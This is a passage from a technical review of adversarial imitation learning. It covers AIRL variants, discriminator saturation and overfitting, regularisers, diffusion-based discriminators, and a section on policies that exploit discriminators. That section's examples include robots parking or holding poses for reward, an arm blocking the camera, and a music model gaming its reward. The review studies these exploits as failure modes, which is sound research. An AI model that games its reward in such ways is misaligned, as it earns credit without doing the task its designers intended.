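- from a healthy ant to one with disabled legs
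- from a healthy ant to one with legs twice as long.

In their learning curves, from five runs per method, PPO followed by SAC performed best overall and nearly matched SAC trained on the true reward. Using PPO for both stages also worked for the original change to the maze. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. The first two changes and the disabled ant's body test different things, so success on all five supports AIRL more strongly than repeating the 2017 tasks would have.

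The length of training may explain part of the disagreement with Gleave and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as learned after 4 million steps in the maze and 9 million with the ant, and rewards saved at six points during the next million steps all worked. Gleave and colleagues stopped after 1 million steps. Their learner matched the expert by then, but that doesn't prove the reward had settled.

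Zhang and colleagues' theoretical explanation for the difference between PPO and SAC is weaker than their experiments. They prove that if SAC trains the learner, the recovered reward contains an extra term

γα E[log π(a′|s′)]

where α is SAC's weight on entropy. The term depends on the policy, and so on the original dynamics. But the proof assumes that the expert maximises reward alone while the learner also maximises entropy. If both have the same entropy bonus, as in Fu and colleagues' proof, it appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. PPO doesn't avoid the bonus either, because AIRL's own reward, f − log π, already contains one.

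SAC adds a second entropy bonus to the one already in AIRL. When the learner matches the expert, the discriminator's reward is flat, so this second bonus would push the learner to act more randomly than the expert. That could distort the reward, but SAC also differs from PPO in reusing old data, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test the two differences separately. They tried TD3, which reuses data without an entropy bonus, but only for imitation, where its results varied widely over ten runs in the maze. Experiments therefore support the advice to learn rewards with PPO, but the explanation hasn't been established.

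### Letting the reward depend on actions

If the state-only restriction reduces the ant's return by more than half, a method that removes it safely would be valuable. Qureshi and colleagues tried to do this with empowerment-regularised AIRL (EAIRL), which lets the reward depend on actions. Ordinary AIRL can learn any potential h for the shaping term, but EAIRL uses empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. Empowerment is high where different actions reliably lead to different states and low where they all lead to the same one.

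EAIRL estimates empowerment with an additional network that predicts which action connected two successive states. The estimate serves as the potential in the discriminator, and training also encourages the policy to seek states with high empowerment. Qureshi and colleagues expect this to keep the policy from converging too early on a narrow imitation of the demonstrations, which would leave the reward trained on little other behavior.

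On the disabled ant, EAIRL scored 348.4, which was 81% of the true-reward return and twice state-only AIRL's score. In the maze it scored −7.01, slightly better than state-only AIRL's −8.07. It also imitated about as well as unrestricted AIRL in unchanged environments, scoring 1,870 on HalfCheetah. Both transfer tasks came from Fu and colleagues, but the EAIRL researchers built their own versions and ran AIRL themselves.

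EAIRL isn't guaranteed to get such results elsewhere, because empowerment needn't resemble the value the expert places on a state. The line-following robot has equal control on and off the line, so its empowerment is the same in both states and the shaping term is constant. If the learner matches the expert, EAIRL then recovers the entangled reward log π_E, up to a constant. EAIRL may do well on the ant because control over its legs happens to be valuable in that task.

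Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, take a different approach with their method, DARL. They reason that an action-dependent reward can contain shaping only if the discriminator can work out which state comes next. DARL therefore hides that information:

1. One network encodes the state and another encodes the action, and the discriminator sees only the two codes.
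2. A third network tries to predict the next state from the codes.
3. Training adjusts the encoders to help the discriminator while making this prediction fail.
4. Every five rounds, the program saves the encoders and the discriminator. The final reward is the average of −log(1 − D) over all the saved copies, about 100 of them.

The fourth step addresses forgetting by the discriminator. On HalfCheetah, Luo and colleagues used discriminators saved throughout a GAIL run to score a separate learner's behaviour, from its first attempts to its best. Early discriminators distinguished poor behaviour, but the final one gave it more reward than good behaviour. Averaging over the whole run keeps the early discriminators' scores in the reward.

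For the transfer test, they set gravity in each episode to one of 20 values between about half and nearly twice the Earth's. They trained new policies on each frozen reward and measured "reward consistency", the share of successive policy updates for which the learned and true rewards changed in the same direction. Random guessing would give a consistency of about 50%.

| Task | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state and action | GAIL | GAIL with stored data |
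|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Policies trained on DARL's rewards also performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, while the other rewards mostly failed. Survival bias may have helped on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, where falling normally ends the episode. But it can't explain the result on HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early, and GAIL did poorly despite using the same reward formula.

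Changing gravity is milder than moving a wall or removing a leg. A copied GAIL policy still worked well enough for Luo and colleagues to use it as a benchmark, and DARL did at least as well. GAIL with stored data also had higher consistency than state-only AIRL on every task, though its reward has no protection against shaping. Forgetting may therefore have mattered more than entanglement in this test. But both parts of DARL contributed. On HalfCheetah, without the penalty on predicting the next state, new policies learned under normal gravity but not under changed gravity, and saving more discriminators generally gave better results.

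DARL is sensitive to the weight of that penalty. A weight that is too low leaves the dynamics in the codes, and one that is too high removes information the reward needs. For the line-following robot, the action alone determines the next state, so a strong penalty would erase the action and leave a state-only discriminator. That would suit a designer who rewards being on the line but not one who rewards steering. DARL is still limited by what demonstrations from one environment can reveal. It replaces a fixed restriction on the reward with a preference for whatever is least informative about the next state, and the weight of that preference has to be tuned. Luo and colleagues chose the four tasks and the range of gravity themselves, and didn't use the maze or the disabled ant in their main comparison.

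### Several rewards for one task

*oIRL* (2020) keeps the state-only restriction but divides the task among "options", which are sub-policies that each run for several steps until a learned rule ends them. A higher-level policy chooses which option to run next. Each option has its own AIRL discriminator, and therefore its own reward. This is meant to help because a complicated task may combine several goals, and a single reward fitted to all of them could generalise badly. In tests on simulated bodies and grid worlds, the paper reports better transfer than its baselines and comparable results on standard imitation tasks.

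Dividing the reward introduces a new ambiguity. Demonstrations usually don't record which option the expert was using, so oIRL infers it from the learner's higher-level policy. Two training runs could divide the same demonstrations differently and assign different rewards to the same state. For the method to transfer, both the rewards and the division of the task must still apply under the new dynamics. For example, moving a wall in a maze may change the stages of the route even if the goal stays in the same place.

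## Discriminators that are too accurate or overfit

A learner can improve only if better behaviour earns a higher reward than worse behaviour. A discriminator can label everything correctly and still not provide such a reward. If it separates the expert from the learner perfectly, it may give nearly equal scores to everything the learner does. If it has memorised a few demonstrations, it may give low scores to good behaviour that is missing from them.

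### Scores that no longer separate better from worse

Suppose the line-following robot can drift any distance from the line. The expert stays within 1 cm of the line, and the learner never gets closer than 3 cm. The table compares two discriminators that both label the learner's behavior correctly, giving all of it a negative logit.

| Learner's distance from the line | Logit, graded discriminator | −log(1 − D) | Logit, saturated discriminator | −log(1 − D) |
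|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | −4.0 | 0.018 | −15.0 | 0.0000003 |
| 10 cm | −2.0 | 0.127 | −15.1 | 0.0000003 |
| 3 cm | −0.5 | 0.474 | −14.9 | 0.0000003 |

Moving from 20 cm to 3 cm multiplies the reward by 26 with the graded discriminator but adds almost no reward with the saturated one. Yet the saturated discriminator has the lower log loss, so ordinary training favours it. The discriminator's loss on a learner pair, −log(1 − D), is also GAIL's reward for that pair, so any update that lowers the loss on the learner's behaviour also lowers the reward for it.

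Using the logit or log D as the reward solves only part of the problem. Both are about −15 for the saturated discriminator, so the rewards no longer vanish. But the remaining differences of 0.1 or 0.2 are due to chance in the network's weights, and here they give 20 cm a higher reward than 10 cm. Rescaling the rewards would also amplify these chance differences.

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) uses a result that Arjovsky and Bottou proved for GANs to explain the problem. If two distributions don't overlap, the optimal discriminator classifies every sample correctly and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. GAIL's policy update doesn't use that gradient, but the reward is still constant wherever the discriminator's output is. A discriminator that is too weak has the same problem, because it outputs about one half for everything.

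### Demonstrations the discriminator has memorised

Overfitting is a separate problem, caused by having too few demonstrations. Eleven demonstrations of 1,000 steps, with only every twentieth step kept, contain 550 expert pairs, which a neural network can easily memorise.

Suppose a discriminator gives a logit of 8 to the recorded steps and −5 to the steps of another run by the same expert. Under −log(1 − D), a learner that reproduced the other run exactly would get a reward of 0.007 per step, compared with 8.0 for the recorded steps. It could get more only by copying accidental details of the recording.

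Scoring a demonstration held out from training can show whether a discriminator is overfit or only very accurate. An overfit discriminator scores it much lower than the training demonstrations, while one that is only very accurate scores it about as highly.

### How regularisers restrain the classifier

Several remedies limit how steeply the discriminator's output can change. A gradient penalty adds a term to the loss,

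λ × (‖∇h(x)‖ − k)²

where h is the logit, x is a random blend of an expert pair and a learner pair, and k is the target slope, usually 0 or 1. Spectral normalisation imposes a firm limit instead. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch any input. The logits of two inputs then can't differ by more than the distance between the inputs.

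If the expert's and the learner's behaviour are two units apart, for example, a discriminator that has this limit and treats them symmetrically can give them logits no further apart than 1 and −1. The reward now rises gradually as the learner moves towards the expert, from 0.31 where it starts to 0.69 halfway there. Rescaling the observations changes the strength of the limit, which depends on the units of the inputs.

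Dropout and weight decay are standard tools from supervised learning. Dropout randomly sets some of the network's inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step, so the discriminator can't rely on a single detail. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, which keeps the logits small unless training repeatedly increases them.

Other methods change the training targets. Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of expert and learner pairs, with labels blended in the same proportion, so intermediate behaviour gets intermediate scores. An entropy bonus rewards the discriminator for outputs close to one half. Positive-unlabelled GAIL (PUGAIL) assumes that a share η of the learner's behaviour is already as good as the expert's, and corrects the loss so that the discriminator isn't trained to reject all of it. Without the clipping that some versions add, the discriminator's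 optimal output D is η times the density ratio wherever that product is below 1. When the learner matches the expert, η = 0.7 therefore gives D = 0.7 instead of 0.5.

A low learning rate can also help, because the discriminator then changes little between policy updates and the learner can change its behaviour before the discriminator separates it perfectly from the expert's. A large buffer of past behaviour, like DAC's, makes the learner's data more varied and so harder to memorise.

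### Which regularisers work best

In a large study, Orsini and colleagues compared seven regularisers with one another and with using none. Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse and did about as well as one another. This surprised the researchers, who had not seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation before. The ranking stayed the same when they gave each regulariser its best settings.

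Some of those settings were unusually strong. Dropout worked best at 50% for inputs and 75% for hidden units, and the best weight decay coefficient was far larger than is normal in supervised learning. A single hidden layer worked best for the discriminator on every task.

In a follow-up with 30 runs per setting, regularisers made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but helped on Humanoid and the tasks with a simulated hand. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis had concluded in 2020 that off-policy adversarial imitation needs a gradient penalty to work well. But Orsini and colleagues got excellent results without any explicit regulariser on four of the five tasks from that study, and didn't test the fifth. They point out that the earlier study used only one configuration of the other settings.

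Regularisation helped more with human demonstrations than with demonstrations from trained policies. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator can overfit more easily to human idiosyncrasies. PUGAIL was the best regulariser on the only two tasks with human data.

The learning rate can partly replace a regulariser. With PUGAIL, the entropy bonus or no regulariser, the best discriminator learning rate was 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy. With the other methods, performance depended much less on the rate, and 0.00003 worked best. PUGAIL and the entropy bonus change only the loss, while most of the others act on the network itself. Orsini and colleagues therefore suspect that a very low rate acts as a regulariser when the network itself is not regularised. Comparing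 all the methods at one learning rate would make some of them look worse than they are.

### Limiting the information in the discriminator

Peng and colleagues restrict what the discriminator can know about each state. Their variational discriminator bottleneck works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each state into a Gaussian distribution over 128 numbers, described by a mean and a spread.
2. The program draws a random sample from that distribution, and a simple classifier labels the sample as the expert's or the learner's.
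3. Training measures the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions and a fixed standard Gaussian. This divergence is an upper limit on the average information that a sample carries about the state.
4. If the divergence exceeds a chosen limit, the program increases the penalty on it. If it falls below the limit, the program reduces the penalty.

A discriminator needs one bit of information per sample, or 0.69 nats, to perfectly classify an equal mixture of expert and learner samples. Peng and colleagues set the limit on this information to 0.5. In nats, this means the discriminator's average log loss can't fall below 0.19, and it must mislabel at least about 5% of the samples. Adding a fixed amount of noise to the inputs gives no such guarantee, because the noise hardly matters if the expert and learner samples are far apart.

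Variational adversarial imitation learning (VAIL) was tested on a simulated humanoid. Each skill had a single motion-capture recording of about 100 samples. The table gives the average error in joint rotation, in radians, so lower is better.

| Reward | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with noisy inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
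| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| VAIL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| VAIL with gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Designed by hand | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

VAIL cut GAIL's error by more than half on every skill except running. VAIL with a gradient penalty was the best learned reward on four of the five skills, and it beat the hand-designed reward on dancing and running. VAIL was also the only method tested that learned to run from video, as GAIL and a reward based on pixel differences both failed. A fixed penalty worked worse than the adjustable one. When it was too small, it did no better than GAIL, and when it was large, it sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy.

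The bottleneck also improved AIRL. Peng and colleagues learned state-only rewards in two mazes and used each reward to train a new policy in a mirrored version of its maze. In the maze with one wall, AIRL scored −15.3, the bottleneck raised this to −10.0, and a gradient penalty alone raised it to −9.1. In the maze with two walls, AIRL scored about zero with or without the gradient penalty. The bottleneck raised the score to 74.0, though results varied widely between runs, and adding the gradient penalty raised it to 156.5, about the same as the expert's 153.2. Some of AIRL's failures to transfer may therefore come from an overfitted discriminator rather than from rewards that are entangled with the dynamics.

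### What theory guarantees about convergence

Training may not converge even with a well-behaved discriminator. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) treats training as a dynamical system in which the policy and the discriminator each change at a rate that depends on the other. It examines whether a perfect match between the policy and the expert, with D at one half everywhere, is an equilibrium, a state that training would not leave.

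If GAIL includes its entropy bonus, a policy that matches the expert is provably not an equilibrium. The discriminator's reward is flat at that point, so the bonus makes the policy drift towards more random behaviour, even with unlimited data and a perfect network. Without the bonus, the match is an equilibrium. Ho and Ermon rarely used the bonus, so this theorem doesn't explain instability in most of their experiments. But an equilibrium can also be unstable, and training may circle around it without reaching it.

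To stabilise training, Luo and colleagues borrow the idea of a controller from engineering. They add one correction that pulls D towards one half and another that cancels the policy's drift. They then prove asymptotic stability, which means that training converges to the match if it starts close enough. The proof has restrictive assumptions:

- It considers one step at a time and ignores how actions affect later states.
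- The policy and discriminator change continuously, not in separate updates.
- The strengths of the two corrections satisfy certain inequalities.
- The policy's correction uses the expert's action probabilities, which are what the learner is trying to find out.

The one-step model also lets each action's probability change independently, so the probabilities need not add up to one. Some of the drift that the controller cancels therefore couldn't occur in a real policy.

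The practical method, C-GAIL, keeps only the discriminator's correction and has no convergence guarantee. It subtracts

(k/2) × (D − 1/2)²

from the discriminator's objective. For a pair that only the learner visits, the best output is still 0 unless k is greater than 2. With k = 10, the best output is 0.35. Luo and colleagues tried k = 0.1, 1 and 10 and found that all three made training faster and steadier. Preventing saturation can't be the whole explanation, because the two smaller values still allow it.

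Luo and colleagues added the penalty to DAC and used four demonstrations per task. Training converged five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah. On Ant, returns fluctuated over about a tenth of their range without the penalty. By the end of training, the distance between the learner's states and the expert's was less than half as large on all five tasks. With ordinary GAIL, the penalty raised the return on Ant from 2,087 to 2,411, compared with the expert's 2,408.

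Luo and colleagues also summarise earlier convergence results. One proof shows that GAIL reaches a stationary point, where updates stop, but the policy at that point may not match the expert. Proofs that the policy does match the expert rely on strong assumptions, such as independent samples, environments with linear structure or a strongly concave objective. None of these results guarantees that an ordinary neural-network discriminator and policy will converge to the expert's behaviour.

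### Diffusion and flow-matching discriminators

Another approach replaces the plain classifier with a generative model. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to its training data. Its prediction error is usually small for inputs that resemble the training data and larger for others, so the error can be used to measure similarity.

*DiffAIL* (2023) was an early method that built this error into the discriminator. *SD2AIL* (2025) defines D as the average of exp(−error) over the noise levels and the reward as −log(1 − D). An error of 0.1 at every level gives D = 0.90, and an error of 2 gives 0.14.

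*Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2024), or DRAIL, gives the model a label as an extra input. The model predicts the noise once with the label "expert" and once with the label "learner", and D is a sigmoid of the difference:

D = sigmoid(error as learner − error as expert)

If the diffusion model's prediction error is 1.0 under the learner label and 0.2 under the expert label, then D = 0.69. The DRAIL paper reports better results than earlier methods and includes plots in which DRAIL's rewards are smoother than GAIL's. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024), which applies a similar idea to pairs of successive states, points out that a diffusion model must predict a pattern of noise, whereas an ordinary discriminator only outputs one number. This may make shortcuts harder to learn. But the discriminator can still saturate, because training uses the log loss, which the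 model can lower by making its predictions worse under the wrong label.

Flow matching is a related technique in which a network learns to predict the direction and length of a straight line from random noise to a data point, given points along the line. In *FM-IRL*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the prediction error in a discriminator like DRAIL's, with the logit as the reward. They warn that such an expressive discriminator can easily overfit the expert's data and mislead the learner in unfamiliar states. To counter this, they also train the policy to copy the actions in state-action pairs that the flow-matching model generates.

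Their later method, FA-OPD, queries the model for actions at states the learner has visited. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other methods on six simulated tasks, with four runs per method. The first four columns give success rates and the last two give returns.

| Method | Ant to a goal | Maze | Rotating a cube | Picking up a block | Hopper | Walker2d |
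|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 2,922 | 1,698 |
| VAIL | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 2,878 | 1,157 |
| AIRL | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 8 | −5 |
| DRAIL | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 3,183 | 3,123 |
| FA-OPD | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 3,359 | 4,164 |
| Cloning with a diffusion model | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1,433 | 2,204 |

DRAIL beat GAIL on five of the six tasks, and FA-OPD beat both on all six. VAIL beat GAIL on only two, so its large advantage in motion imitation doesn't extend to every task. AIRL scored close to zero on Hopper and Walker2d, which suggests that its settings didn't suit these tasks.

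FA-OPD's lead also can't be credited to its reward alone, because the policy copies generated actions too. Without this copying, the policy learned to pick up the block more slowly and less well. Too much copying slowed learning as well, and combining it with the reward worked best when the copying was of intermediate strength.

Wan and colleagues tested generalisation by varying the starting and goal positions more than the demonstrations did. With slightly more variation, GAIL's success rate at rotating the cube fell from about 0.91 to nearly 0.5. FA-OPD stayed above 0.95 with up to 1.5 times the original variation. DRAIL's and VAIL's success rates at picking up the block held roughly steady with 1.25 times the variation, then dropped sharply. Overfitted rewards would produce this pattern, though the policies could also have overfitted.

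A better discriminator can't make up for very poor demonstrations. When the Walker2d demonstrations had an average return of only 265, FA-OPD scored 99, while a diffusion policy trained by behavioral cloning scored 247. When the demonstrations averaged 1,966, FA-OPD scored 2,093 and the cloned policy scored 1,270. Wan and colleagues explain that near-novice demonstrations contain too little information for a useful reward.

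FA-OPD's account of saturation is less convincing. FA-OPD claims that dividing the difference between the two errors by a "temperature" of 0.1 keeps the discriminator's output D away from 0 and 1, but this makes the difference ten times larger and pushes D closer to 0 or 1. A difference of 0.5 gives D = 0.62 without the temperature and 0.993 with it. The method can still work because its reward is the logit, which stays proportional to the difference however close D gets to 0 or 1.

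### Motion priors and rewards that stay fixed

Animators and roboticists use adversarial imitation to make simulated characters move naturally. The best-known method is Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), from 2021. Like GAIfO's, its discriminator takes two successive states as input, because motion-capture recordings don't include actions. It produces an unrestricted score d instead of a probability. Training pushes d towards 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the learner's, using squared error, and the reward is

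r = max(0, 1 − (d − 1)²/4)

This gives a reward of 1 when d = 1, 0.75 when d = 0, and 0 when d is −1 or less. A separate task reward, such as one for walking in a given direction, can be added to control the purpose of the movement while the discriminator controls its style. AMP also applies a gradient penalty on the recorded motion. Saturation is still possible, because the learner gets no style reward if the discriminator outputs −1 for everything it does.

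Using a diffusion model as the discriminator, as DRAIL does, can also reduce overfitting. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapts DRAIL to pairs of successive states and uses it to train a low-level movement policy. The paper describes DRAIL's rewards as more robust than an ordinary discriminator's and less prone to overfitting the demonstrations.

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, remove the contest between learner and discriminator altogether. In their example of AMP learning a stylised walk, the policy eventually learned the task, but its performance fluctuated throughout training and had deteriorated at 16 million samples. They attribute such problems to a reward that keeps changing. NEAR instead learns its rewards before the policy starts to practise:

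1. Add random noise to the expert's state transitions, at many levels from large to small.
2. Train a network whose gradient points from each noisy transition back towards the original. Its output, the "energy", is higher for transitions closer to the expert's.
3. Freeze the network.
4. Train the policy with the energy for the largest noise level as its reward. This version is spread widely enough to guide an untrained learner.
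5. Move to the next smaller noise level when the average energy has risen by a set proportion, and return to the previous level if it has fallen by as much.

NEAR's network isn't trained on the learner's behaviour, so it can't saturate by learning to recognise it. The reward still changes when the noise level changes, but the reward function for each level is fixed. On simulated humanoid tasks such as walking and martial arts, Diwan and colleagues report results comparable to AMP's on several measures. These results support NEAR as an alternative to AMP more than as a way to improve the final motion.

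A fixed reward also loses the correction that comes from updating a discriminator. NEAR's energy estimates how common a transition is in the expert's data, but does not compare that with how common it is in the learner's. If the fixed reward were the logarithm of the expert's occupancy and there were no entropy bonus, the original line-following robot would learn to steer every time, and the reward would not change to correct it.

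Freezing the reward also gives the learner unlimited time to find the reward's errors. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* warns that the learner can discover states that look nothing like the expert's but where a frozen diffusion model still predicts the noise well. The method therefore keeps training its diffusion model on the learner's behaviour, which brings back the changing reward that NEAR was designed to avoid.

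## How policies exploit what the discriminator misses

A learner exploits the discriminator when its reward rises but its performance on the demonstrated task does not. Looping for extra reward fits this definition, but the reward formula causes it. In other cases, the discriminator's scores mislead the learner because the discriminator cannot detect a difference between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrations, because it has no data on some behaviour, or because its scores are out of date.

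### Three ways to earn reward without doing the task

Suppose the line-following robot must now travel along the line as well as stay on it. The expert travels 10 cm at every step and spends 95% of its steps on the line.

A discriminator whose only input is whether the robot is on the line cannot detect movement. Suppose the expert is on the line in 95% of its steps, and a clumsy learner travels just as fast but is on the line in only 60%. The optimal D is then 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60) = 0.61 on the line and 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40) = 0.11 off it. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, the learner averages 0.62 per step, but it can earn 0.95 per step by parking on the line. Retraining the discriminator doesn't help for long, because a robot that rocks on the spot and is off the line in 5% of its steps matches the expert on the only input, so D stays at one half.

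A policy can also exploit wrong scores in regions where the discriminator has no data. Suppose the discriminator's input is the robot's sideways position z, in centimetres to the right of the line. The expert stays close to zero, and the learner has so far strayed only to the right, by 10 to 20 cm. The logit h = 2 − 0.4z separates them well, since it is 2 on the line and −2 to −6 for the learner. But no data constrains the logit on the left side, where it reaches 10 at z = −20. The robot therefore earns a reward of 10.0 per step for driving 20 cm to the left of the line, compared with 2.1 for driving on it.

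A policy can exploit even a discriminator with correct scores everywhere once the discriminator stops updating. Suppose the expert drives forward in half its steps and corrects its direction in the other half, while the learner corrects in only 20%. The best D is 0.71 for correcting and 0.38 for driving, which gives rewards of 1.25 and 0.49. If these rewards never change, the best policy corrects its direction at every step and never moves, which raises the learner's average reward from 0.64 to 1.25.

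### Missing features in character animation

In *Adversarial Motion Priors* (AMP, 2021), the discriminator receives a character's joint angles, its velocities and the positions of its hands and feet in two successive states. Without the velocity inputs, a character that was supposed to learn a roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. Two successive poses already imply the velocities, but the discriminator evidently made too little use of that information.

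AMP's character also failed to learn a front flip and instead shuffled forward to avoid falling. This is a weaker example of exploitation because the paper describes the shuffle as a local optimum. The discriminator may have scored a real flip higher, but the learner may never have found one.

Designers sometimes leave features out of the discriminator's input on purpose. AMP's discriminator receives no information about the task, so the same motion data can serve many tasks. *MESSI* (2026), which trains simulated footballers, gives its discriminator data about the player's body but not the ball. A convincing kick that misses can therefore earn a high style reward, and a separate task reward has to penalise the miss. Leaving features out is safe only if the task reward covers what the discriminator cannot detect.

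### Errors where there are no data

The clearest examples of policies exploiting a lack of data involve a reward model closely related to the discriminator. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trained reward models on camera images labelled with the true reward, then trained policies on the models' predictions. A two-legged walker held a walking pose without moving and kept receiving high predicted rewards. A robot arm that had to lift an object dropped it while the gripper was out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. Another arm, which had to stack cubes, blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

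Xu and Denil also tried a common safeguard, training several reward models and using the lowest prediction. This helped at first on the walker, but performance soon deteriorated because none of the models was reliable in the states the policy reached.

An adversarial discriminator is harder to exploit because it trains on the learner's own behaviour. Once the robot drives to the left of the line, those positions enter the training data with the label "learner". How well this works depends on how fast the discriminator adapts. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial training to written reasoning, states that a single discriminator update per policy step leaves the reward noisy and open to exploitation. Its remedies are more discriminator updates, buffers of past examples and a limit on the size of each reward.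 The limit reduces the reward for an exploit but doesn't remove the incentive. If the robot's logit could not exceed 3, driving to the left would still give a higher reward than staying on the line.

### Training against a frozen discriminator

In their study of transferable rewards, Luo and colleagues directly tested what happens when the discriminator is no longer updated. Their GAIL learners reached between 97% and 108% of the expert's return on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The researchers then froze each final discriminator and trained a new policy on it from scratch in the same environment. None of these new policies reached the expert's level. New policies trained on rewards averaged over discriminators from the whole run did much better, matching the expert on every task except Hopper.

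Restricting the discriminator's information, as VAIL does, did not reliably solve the problem. In the tests under changed gravity, VAIL's frozen reward moved in the same direction as the true reward in 87% of policy updates on Hopper but only 32% on Ant, little better than GAIL's 26%.

A policy that starts from scratch can fail without finding any exploit, because the final discriminator no longer detects early mistakes. Training an already competent policy against a frozen discriminator fits the definition of exploitation more closely. *ASE* (2022) does something similar. It first trains a low-level policy that can produce many natural movements, then freezes the discriminator and uses it as part of the reward for new tasks. *ASE* notes that policies trained against a fixed discriminator often learn unnatural behaviour that exploits its quirks. It largely avoided this because the new policy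 only chooses which skills the low-level policy performs, rather than controlling the joints directly. Limiting what the learner can do therefore partly replaced updating the discriminator, but it also ruled out movements that the low-level policy cannot produce.

A frozen reward can also have a ceiling. *ExpertGen* (2026) compares its own method with score-matching motion priors, which freeze a diffusion model of the expert's actions and pay

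r = exp(−w × error)

where the error is the model's squared error in predicting noise and w sets how strict the reward is. The reward never exceeds 1, so one wildly wrong score cannot outweigh everything else, but the ceiling doesn't prevent exploits.

### What further updates can repair

Continued updating repairs an exploit if the discriminator can detect the difference between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, and retain it across updates. If the discriminator retains only the latest behaviour, the robot that drives to the left of the line can alternate between left and right indefinitely. An update on the robot's new positions changes the logit to 2 + 0.4z, which penalises the left and rewards the right. The robot then moves back to the right, and the next update reverses the slope again.

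Keeping data from both sides ends the cycle but doesn't solve the problem by itself. A linear logit cannot be lower on both sides than in the middle, so with equal data from left and right, the best fit is a constant. A curved logit, such as 2 − 0.04z², gives 2 on the line and −2 at 10 cm on either side. The discriminator therefore needs data from old exploits and enough flexibility to reject all of them at once.

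In Abbeel and Ng's early method, as Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out, each new classifier has to separate the expert from every strategy the learner has found so far. Replay buffers enforce this less strictly, because old behaviour becomes a smaller share of the data as training continues.

Further updates cannot correct the parked robot's behaviour because the discriminator still lacks the input it needs to detect it. Updating can also destabilise training. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) uses a discriminator to stop a music model from earning its task reward with unrealistic chords. Updating the discriminator jointly with the policy made learning less stable, so the method uses a two-phase schedule that adapts the discriminator's updates.

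### Cues that have nothing to do with the task

As the learner's behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's, each discriminator update favours other differences between their data. Suppose a robot is learning to follow a line on a white floor, but the expert demonstrations were recorded on a grey one. A discriminator that uses only floor colour is always right, so the learner's reward is close to zero whether or not it follows the line. This is the reverse of exploitation, in which a policy earns high reward for incorrect behaviour.

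If the learner can control the cue, it can exploit the same mistake. A robot that finds a grey patch on the white floor can stay there and collect a high reward. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns more generally that the learner may settle in states that contain no meaningful behaviour. Its proposed regulariser favours features whose relation to the label stays the same across different parts of the data.

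Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied irrelevant cues with simulated robot arms. They recorded 100 human demonstrations of each task and gave the discriminator camera images. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block, with or without a green and a blue block nearby. The extra blocks didn't affect the task, but their starting positions identified each demonstration. The ordinary discriminator memorised all 100 layouts and reached perfect accuracy.

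Two checks support this explanation. The learner did much better when practice episodes started from the layouts in the demonstrations, so that the layout no longer distinguished the learner from the expert. The researchers also used the discriminator to score 25 demonstrations held out from training. Its output approached 1 on the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the held-out ones, so it misclassified expert behaviour as the learner's.

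Their remedy, TRAIL, uses images in which only irrelevant features can distinguish expert from learner. The first ten frames of each episode serve this purpose, because neither has done anything useful yet. If G is the usual discriminator objective, which is higher when the discriminator separates the two sources better, TRAIL maximises

G(all frames) − G(early frames)

The second term applies only while the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly. Training thus removes any cue already visible at the start, and nobody has to list the cues in advance.

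TRAIL also restarts a practice episode early when the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row, which suggests that the learner is succeeding. Success then remains rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator can keep using it to recognize the expert.

The table gives the best scores, out of a possible 200, from the first 12 hours of training. "Augmentation" means random changes to the images, such as cropping or altered brightness.

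| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
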